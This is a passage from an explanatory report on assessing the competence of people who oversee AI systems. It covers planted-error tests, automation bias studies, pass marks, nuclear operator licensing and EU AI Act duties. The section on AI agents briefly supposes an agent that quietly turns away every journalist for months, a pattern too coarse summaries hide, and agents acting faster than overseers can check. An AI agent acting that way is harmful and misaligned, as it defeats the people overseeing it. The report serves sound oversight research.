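|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 18 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.81 | −0.38 |
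| Second half | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| Alternative second half | 14 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.05 | 0 |

In the second row, A still distinguishes errors as well as before but has become more reluctant to object, perhaps because she is tired of moving scans. In the third row, she distinguishes errors less well, which suggests she is looking less carefully. A break is more likely to help with inattention than with reluctance. With 20 errors in each half, a single overseer's results could easily differ this much by chance. The shift should also include the usual pressures. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a test without those targets could make overseers look more careful than they are.

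### Unfair outputs

Signal detection theory requires a right answer for every output, and questions of fairness often don't have one. Langer and colleagues argue that assessors who want to apply the theory to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* gives the example of a hiring system that selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male ones. The women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which is numerical evidence of unfairness. But if there are ten candidates of each sex, the system has selected three women and four men, and selecting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer or her supervisor will often have discretion to decide whether the result is unfair, and it is unclear whether she has to follow the provider's interpretation of fairness. Unless the right decision can be established, nobody can show that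 automation bias led her to a wrong one.

The employer could choose a standard of fairness before the test and teach it to the overseers. The test would then measure how well they apply that standard, which is useful but doesn't show that they would recognise other kinds of unfairness. The overseers would also have to review decisions in batches, because a single rejection can't reveal a difference in selection rates.

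Another option is fuzzy signal detection theory, which allows an output to be partly an error. Suppose a panel rates an output's unfairness *s* at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer objects with strength *r* = 0.4. The output then counts as 0.4 of a hit (the smaller of the two), 0.3 of a miss (*s* − *r*) and 0.3 of a correct acceptance (1 − *s*). If *r* were greater than *s*, the excess would count as a false alarm. *A signal Improvement to signal detection* (2020) reports that the usual formulas still work with these partial counts, and that they give higher discrimination scores than the traditional method when an event's category is ambiguous. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. And if 0.7 just means that seven of ten panel members called the output unfair, the method treats disagreement among the panel as partial unfairness in the output.

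### Measuring automation bias

Overseer B's high threshold may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept outputs without adequate checking, or he may have opened every scan and decided that the evidence was too weak. To tell which, the assessor also needs a log of what he looked at. If he never opened a misranked scan, he relied on the system instead of checking. If he opened it, recognised the bleed and still left the rank alone, he gave the system more weight than his own reading of the scan, and telling him to check more scans won't help.

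A more precise measure compares what people decide with and without the system. Suppose an overseer recognises the urgency of 30 of the 40 misranked scans when she sees them without a rank. With the ranks visible, she leaves nine of those 30 where the system ranked them. Seeing the ranks has led her to abandon 30 per cent of her correct judgements. The two sessions should be weeks apart, or use different scans of equal difficulty, so that she doesn't remember her first answers.

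In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. They were told that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but during the experiment its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten trials to 60, 50 and finally 0 per cent. Half the physicians saw the AI's recommendation first. The others had to make their own judgement before seeing the recommendation and could then revise that judgement, a procedure researchers call cognitive forcing.

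Average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians must have accepted 42 per cent of its recommendations. Making a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation didn't help. In the last block, physicians who did so were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first.

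The physicians' unaided judgements did not get worse over the four blocks, so fatigue probably does not explain the decline. Their confidence in those judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves instead of the system, partly because of the 96 per cent figure.

Only six of the 48 mentioned declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. So people can reject many individual errors without realising that the system has broken down. A planted-error test for the CT overseer should include a gradual decline as well as isolated errors, and end with a question about the decline.

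The experiment has limits. The decline was rapid and always came in the same order. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, so the AI's errors may not fully explain the poor results there. The physicians had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information.

The results show why an assessor needs to define success. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible criteria: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the first block, the physicians failed the first criterion, since accepting every recommendation would have made them right 90 per cent of the time. In the other three blocks, they met the first criterion by beating the failing AI, but failed the second by doing worse than unaided physicians.

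Gaube and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues as evidence that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively. The Rieger paper is about why highly reliable decision support often leads to suboptimal performance.

Automation bias should also depend on who people think made the error. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw one piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, with a randomly assigned label attributing the mark to either a colleague or an AI system. The mark was always either too harsh (the work deserved 8) or too lenient (the work deserved 2). Teachers could see a list of which of the five answers were correct. They then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the right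 one.

A teacher who left a harsh mark of 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. On average, teachers were 1.39 points off when the harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 when it was labelled as the AI's. The study's regression puts the difference at 0.30 points, or 22 per cent, though the raw averages differ by only about 14 per cent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. A hospital that planted errors in only one direction, such as ranks that are too low, could therefore miss a bias that appears with errors in the other direction.

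The reason for the effect is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of it to teachers who saw the AI as able and responsible. But they report that teachers rated the AI far less favourably than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with a general belief in its ability. Because no teacher saw a correct mark, the experiment can't distinguish teachers who recognise errors from those who change every mark.

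### Confidence displays, warnings and feedback

Hospitals may hope that displaying a system's confidence will help people catch its errors. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who judged whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Four groups had help from an AI system that was wrong in 8 of 40 cases, and a fifth group worked alone. Everyone learned after each decision whether it was right.

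People working alone were right 78 per cent of the time. Those who saw only the AI's predictions were right 79 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 80 per cent they would have reached by accepting every prediction. The groups that also saw the AI's confidence in each prediction (82.5 per cent) or its past accuracy for similar individuals (81.5 per cent) did significantly better than people working alone.

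The researchers chose the eight wrong predictions so that the display gave an appropriate warning for half of them and showed misleadingly high confidence for the other half. Compared with people who saw only the predictions, both display groups accepted fewer of the errors that came with a warning but more of those that came without one. A test of the CT overseer that used only low-confidence errors would therefore overstate the benefit of a confidence display. The assessor should also plant high-confidence errors and calculate the hit rate for them separately.

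A change in the interface can shift people's thresholds without changing how often they are right. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used d′ and c to compare AI systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people assess hypotheses. It found that expertise in the subject didn't prevent these shifts. The hospital should therefore repeat the test after a redesign, even with its most experienced staff.

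The same two numbers are useful for judging other remedies. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, a 2026 study, reports that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. If a warning only lowers the CT overseers' threshold, they will catch more errors but also make more false overrides. If it makes them look more closely, d′ should rise. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* uses signal detection theory in two online experiments on how the presentation of information affects people's ability to check what an AI system has extracted.

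Feedback can help overseers learn which outputs to question, but in real work it often comes late. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied 26 video game players who commanded aircraft in a naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another how many for attack. Players learned the result only after a series of decisions. They often failed to identify which decisions had caused a defeat and tended to blame one of the advisers, so they changed decisions that had little to do with the problem. The sample was small, and the game used poorly trained advisers only in its easy rounds, which makes it hard to separate the effects of bad advice and difficulty. Still, if someone overseeing a system that ranks scans by urgency hears days later that patients waited too long, they could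 easily draw the wrong lesson. It would be safer to tell them which scan the system misranked and what information in the record could have revealed the error.

### Understanding and error-catching in the same people

To find out whether understanding helps people catch errors, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Few of these experiments did so with a real test of understanding. Rismani and colleagues came closest. Their writing-assistant experiment included a knowledge test and planted errors, but it mainly compared groups rather than individuals.

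Behzad and colleagues asked participants to rate how confident they were that they knew how the AI made its suggestions. The ratings didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though some groups handled the AI's errors better than others. Goulas and colleagues had teachers rate how well they understood the reasoning behind the mark. Both measures are self-ratings and don't test actual understanding.

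Parakh and Feigh came closer to measuring players' mental models by asking them after each game when they thought each adviser had been wrong. The software had also recorded the advice and the players' decisions, so a researcher could compare the players' beliefs with the advisers' actual mistakes and test whether players with accurate beliefs overrode the advice that was wrong. The published analysis concentrates on the players' actions and scores instead.

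The hospital can make the comparison itself by matching each knowledge question to a kind of planted error. It should compare knowledge scores with d′ rather than with the number of errors caught, since an overseer who objects to everything will catch many errors without understanding any of them. Knowing that the validation excluded contrast scans should help an overseer with those scans, but there is no reason to expect it to help her spot a bleed in an ordinary scan. If she answers the question about contrast correctly and still leaves the planted contrast scans where they are, she may be failing to apply what she knows, or she may not have had time to check the records.

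## Deciding whether an overseer is competent

The hospital now has several results for the CT overseer, including her answers to knowledge questions and her false overrides. It must decide whether to let her oversee the ranking alone, train her further or give the job to someone else.

### Minimums and trade-offs

If the hospital adds all the scores into one total, an overseer can pass despite a dangerous gap in her skills. Suppose knowledge and error-catching count for 40 points each and use of the controls for 20, with a pass mark of 75. An overseer with full marks on knowledge and error-catching passes with 80 points, even if she doesn't know how to switch the ranking off.

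A strong result on one part of the assessment should make up for a weak result on another only if it would also do so on shift. An overseer who knows only roughly how fast the radiologists read can partly make up for it by checking the list more often, but nothing makes up for being unable to switch the system off. The hospital should therefore set separate minimums for a few critical facts, for each intervention and for the share of errors she catches, as well as a limit on false overrides. It can combine the remaining knowledge questions into one score.

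Awareness scores shouldn't have a minimum, because they predict performance too weakly, and self-ratings shouldn't count at all.

Each extra minimum score gives competent people another chance to fail. If a competent overseer has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of four independent parts, she has a 66 per cent chance of passing all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

### Setting a pass mark

A pass mark of 70 per cent may be strict or lenient, depending on how hard the questions are. The Angoff method, which the American testing specialist William Angoff described in 1971, takes this into account. Panel members who know the job imagine an overseer who is only just competent and estimate the probability that this person would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the panel's average estimates for each question.

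Here is an illustrative example with three judges and three questions.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For which patients and scans has the maker validated the ranking? | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Why is a low rank weak evidence that a child has no bleed? | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| What order does the list revert to when the ranking is off? | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
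| Total | 2.20 | 1.95 | 2.15 | 2.10 |

The pass mark is 2.1 out of 3, or 70 per cent. Nobody can score 2.1 on three questions, so the hospital would have to set the mark at 2 or 3. On a 30-question test of the same difficulty, the mark would be 21, and rounding would matter much less. The individual judges' totals would range from 19.5 to 22, so a different panel could easily have chosen a slightly different mark. Panels often discuss their estimates, look at real candidates' results and then estimate again. For a new AI system, though, it's possible that nobody has met a borderline overseer yet.

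The method also relies on judges' predictions of what a barely competent overseer would know, which may be less than she needs to know. The judges think half of borderline overseers couldn't say what order the list reverts to when the ranking is switched off, which lowers the pass mark. But an overseer who doesn't know this could switch the ranking off and leave a bleeding patient at the bottom of the list. The hospital should exclude such questions from the calculation and require everyone to get them right.

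For error-catching, the hospital can work out the required catch rate from the harm it would accept. If 100 scans a year get a wrong rank and the hospital would accept ten of them going uncorrected, the overseer has to catch 90 per cent. Somebody still has to decide that ten is acceptable. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report that a working group at a 2025 research seminar likewise concluded that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement. The people who answer for the patients' safety should make that judgement, not whoever writes the test.

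### How much a score can prove

Suppose the overseer catches 18 of 20 planted errors. Her observed rate is 90 per cent, but her true rate, the one she would show over a very large number of similar errors, could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. This 95 per cent confidence interval comes from Wilson's formula, with *p* = 0.9, *n* = 20 and *z* = 1.96:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

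To claim with 95 per cent confidence that an overseer catches at least 90 per cent of a system's errors, a hospital would need to test her on 29 errors and see her catch them all. Someone with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would catch all 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7 per cent. With 28 errors the probability would be 5.2 per cent, just above the 5 per cent limit. If the hospital allows one miss, the test needs 46 errors, and if it allows two, it needs 61.

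A test without room for a miss also fails many good overseers, as the following table shows.

| Pass rule | Chance of passing with a true rate of 80% | With 90% | With 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 18 of 20 | 21% | 68% | 92% |
| 29 of 29 | 0.2% | 5% | 23% |
| At least 54 of 60 | 3% | 61% | 97% |

The 60-error test best separates weak overseers from strong ones. A pass supports the claim that an overseer catches more than 80 per cent of errors, but not the claim that she catches more than 90, and the hospital should say so if asked. All these figures depend on the errors being independent. An overseer who doesn't know about the contrast limit may miss every planted contrast scan for that reason, so the hospital should also look at each kind of error separately.

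Retakes make it easier to pass by luck. An overseer with a true detection rate of 80 per cent has a 21 per cent chance of catching at least 18 of 20 in one attempt, but a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The hospital should therefore limit retakes, require training before each one and use new scans each time.

Knowledge scores are uncertain too. If scores on the 30-question test have a standard deviation of 4 and a reliability of 0.75 (illustrative values), the standard error of one person's score is 4 × √(1 − 0.75), or 2 questions. The difference between a score of 20 and a score of 22 is therefore weak evidence that one person knows more than the other. An examiner could question in person anyone who scores close to the pass mark, instead of relying on the score alone.

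### How the United States licenses nuclear operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made this kind of decision for decades. It licenses each reactor operator individually, for a particular plant. The rules described below are as of 2025.

Candidate reactor operators first have to pass a written exam of 75 multiple-choice questions, with a pass mark of 80 per cent. Candidates for senior operator answer another 25. Examiners choose the topics from a catalogue of the knowledge and abilities the job requires.

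The candidate also has to pass an operating test, however well she does on the written examination. She performs or talks through individual tasks, then works with a crew on simulated faults in a replica of the control room. Examiners rate several competencies separately, so excellent communication can't make up for poor control of the reactor.

The licence lasts six years, and throughout that time operators go through repeated requalification programmes of up to two years each, with an operating test every year and a written examination in each programme. An operator who works fewer than seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in a quarter must complete at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before working alone again.

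Licensing doesn't compensate for a misleading display. At Three Mile Island in 1979, licensed operators cut back the emergency cooling while the reactor was losing water through a valve that was stuck open. A light on the panel showed that the control system had signalled the valve to close, not that it had closed. After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave simulators a larger role.

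The hospital can copy the separate minimums, the simulated faults and the requirement to keep practising. It could also certify an overseer for one version of the CT system, as the NRC does for one plant. It will have more trouble keeping its tests up to date. Engineers who modify a reactor know which pump they replaced and can change the simulator to match, but an update to a machine-learning system may change how it ranks a kind of scan that nobody thought to check.

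Another difference is that a hospital with five overseers can't afford a programme on this scale, but several hospitals with the same system could share a set of test scans.

### What EU law asks of the hospital

Article 26 of the AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The article doesn't define the necessary competence or prescribe a test for it, and the Act doesn't create a licence for overseers. A good test result isn't enough to meet the requirement, since the overseer also needs authority and support.

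Article 26 also requires the hospital to follow the maker's instructions and ensure that any input data it controls suit the system's purpose. The hospital may therefore have to keep children's scans out of the ranking instead of relying on the overseer to find them. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, which gives the assessor a record of past rankings.

Article 4, on AI literacy, is weaker. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this to a duty to "take measures to support" the development of that literacy. Organisations no longer have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers thought the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden,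 particularly on small ones. The requirement in Article 26 still applies, so a hospital can't justify using an untested overseer by saying it offered her a course.

The same regulation postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26. They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. The CT system is probably a medical device, which suggests the later date. But Annex III also covers systems for triaging emergency patients, so the hospital should ask the maker which date applies.

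Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from these duties until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission may also relax some duties for products whose own safety laws offer at least equal protection. That power covers Article 14 of the Act but not Article 26, so the duty to assign competent people would remain.

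Technical standards may eventually provide more detail. The European draft prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, report that it was still a working draft in early 2026 and hadn't reached public enquiry, though the standards bodies aimed to finish by the end of the year. The draft implements the maker's duties, so it may offer little on how a hospital should judge one person. ISO/IEC 42105, an international document on human oversight, was a committee draft in 2025. A hospital shouldn't build its test around either draft, since both could change.

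### Checklists or empirical tests

Without a settled standard, an organisation can try to show compliance by using a checklist, an empirical test or both. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum compare these options in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*.

Checklists are cheap, and auditors already know how to use them. But they show little about whether the oversight works, and they can grow indefinitely as people add items such as the overseer's skills or the length of her shifts. It's also unclear how often to repeat them.

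An empirical test can show whether overseers catch errors, and which interface or working conditions help them. Langer, Lazar and Baum object that these tests require money and people who know how to run them. A result from one workplace may not apply to another, and a reliable conclusion often requires several studies. It is also unclear whether every update or change of staff calls for a new test.

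Some objections apply to both methods. Neither can settle what counts as fair. Small businesses may not have anyone who can work out what compliance requires. Without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one. Writing down the pass marks and the reasons for them before the test makes this harder.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. Testing only then could miss the most important cases, because a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It seems better to decide whether to test based on how much harm a missed error could do. A system that sorts holiday requests may need only a checklist, but one that decides which patient waits for three hours needs a test whatever the checklist shows.

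Compliance work may drift towards paperwork even where testing is possible. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) matched the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them. They distinguish controls, which concern processes and documents, from tests, which measure how something performs. All seven methods they list for human oversight are controls, including assessing whether operators can supervise the system. Five of the seven methods for technical robustness are tests. They don't claim that the list is complete, but an auditor who used only this list could confirm that the CT system has an override without learning whether the overseer uses it on the right scans.

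### Skill loss and retesting

A test measures an overseer's competence on the day they take it, and that competence can fade. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can undermine the skills people need to supervise it. Operators lose skills they don't use, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong, which may require more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

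More recent evidence points the same way but is limited. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after it. This may be skill loss, but the study was observational, and differences between the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

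People may also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which is close to what overseers do. The task was short, so the experiment can't show how much people would learn over months.

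The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, goes further, arguing that better AI can make oversight weaker. But patients may be safer even if the overseer catches a smaller share of errors. Suppose an update cuts wrong ranks from 5 to 1 per cent of scans, while the share of wrong ranks the overseer catches falls from 80 to 60 per cent. The proportion of scans left with a wrong rank still falls, from 1 to 0.4 per cent. She would be less prepared for a night when the system fails badly, though, so the article's call for regular practice without the AI is sensible. Once a month, the CT overseer could sort 20 old scans by urgency without seeing their ranks, then compare her order with the radiologists' final reports.

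An overseer should also be retested after an absence, though there's little evidence on how long the absence has to be. The hospital could start with three months and adjust this when it has results. It should consider when she last corrected a wrong rank as well as the shifts she worked, because an overseer who has been present every week but hasn't made a correction since spring may need practice as much as someone returning from leave.

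After an update, the hospital should test the system before deciding whether to retest people. It can run a stored set of scans through both versions and see which ranks changed.

- If the maker has changed the validation, the display or the controls, overseers should retake the affected parts before using the new version.
- If the ranks of some kind of scan have changed noticeably, overseers need new prediction questions and planted errors of that kind.
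- If nothing relevant has changed, a short notice is probably enough.

Even if none of 300 stored scans changes rank noticeably between versions, up to about 1 per cent of similar scans could still do so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The hospital should also retest an overseer when final reports show that she has begun to miss errors she used to catch.

### AI agents that nobody can follow

AI agents plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, often by using other software. If an agent takes 3,000 actions an hour and an overseer needs five seconds to check each one, she can check 720 an hour, or 24 per cent. Even if she never misjudges an action, she will catch only about 24 per cent of randomly distributed errors. If the pass mark is 90 per cent of errors caught, every overseer will fail, however well trained.

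An assessor can find out whether the person or the task is at fault by replaying the same record at different speeds. If experienced people catch nearly all the errors at a slow pace but few at the real pace, the task is too fast. If they also fail at the slow pace, the record may not contain the information they need. The assessor has good reason to blame someone for failing at the real pace only if other people pass at that pace.

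Checking summaries instead of single actions may not help. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. Approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, but a summary can be too coarse to reveal a harmful pattern before it does damage. For instance, each polite refusal might look reasonable until she discovers that the agent has turned away every journalist for three months.

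Baum and colleagues therefore want the overseer to do much of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she specifies rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she inspects the logs and the agent's justifications, then revises the rules. This is a philosophical proposal, and nobody yet knows how well people would do this work.

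Deciding whether an overseer is competent would require a different test. The overseer could write rules for a simulated agent, and the assessor could count how many harmful actions the rules let through and how many harmless ones they block. The overseer would then look for violations planted in a log and correct the rules. The assessor would also have to check whether the agent followed the rules, since an overseer who wrote good rules shouldn't fail because the agent ignored them.

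Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, but they remained unsure of their impact. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once, so their uncertainty may reflect how the course handled feedback more than log review in general. Still, the study suggests that a one-day test could overestimate how carefully people will read logs in the third month.

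The law offers little help so far. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, consider the AI Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. When even the best overseers fail, an organisation should slow the agent down, restrict what it may do or require approval for irreversible actions. If none of this is practical, the organisation shouldn't use the agent for that task.

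### An assessment plan for the CT overseer

The plan below assumes that the hospital keeps children's and contrast scans in the ranking. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital should set its own before anyone takes the test.

| Stage | What the hospital does | Required result | If the result falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the task | Looks for states the display doesn't distinguish, then has three experienced people try the tests | All three meet the marks below | Change the display, the staffing or the task |
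| 2. Critical facts | Asks about the validation limits, the meaning of a low rank and the order of the list when the ranking is off | Every answer right | Teach the missing facts and ask again with new cases |
| 3. Other knowledge | Gives 30 questions, with a pass mark from the Angoff method | 21 right | Question her in person if she is within two of the mark, otherwise train her |
| 4. Interventions | Has her re-rank a scan, disregard a rank and switch the ranking off in a simulator | Each done without losing a scan | Practise and repeat |
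| 5. Awareness | Halts a simulated shift four times | No pass mark | Use the wrong answers to plan training |
| 6. Error-catching | Plants 60 wrong ranks among 300 scans: 20 low-ranked bleeds, 20 children's scans and 20 contrast scans | At most 6 missed, at most 4 of one kind, and at most 24 false overrides | Find the cause, train her and allow one retest with new scans |
| 7. First month | Pairs her with a colleague and compares her overrides with the final reports | No repeated kind of miss | Extend the supervised period |
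| 8. Upkeep | Gives her monthly practice without ranks, and repeats stages 2, 4 and 6 every year | The same marks | Supervise her until she passes |
| 9. Early retest | Repeats the relevant stages after a significant update, three months' absence or a run of missed errors | The same marks | Supervise her until she passes |

Stage 6 takes the longest, at 30 hours, or about four shifts, for someone reading ten scans an hour. It is also demanding, because an overseer needs a discrimination (d′) of about 2.6 to catch 90 per cent of the errors while overriding only 10 per cent of the correct ranks. If the experienced people in stage 1 can't do that, the hospital should improve the system or the working conditions before it considers lowering the marks.

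If she passes, the hospital should record which software version and which shifts she may oversee, the results that support the decision, and the date of her next test.
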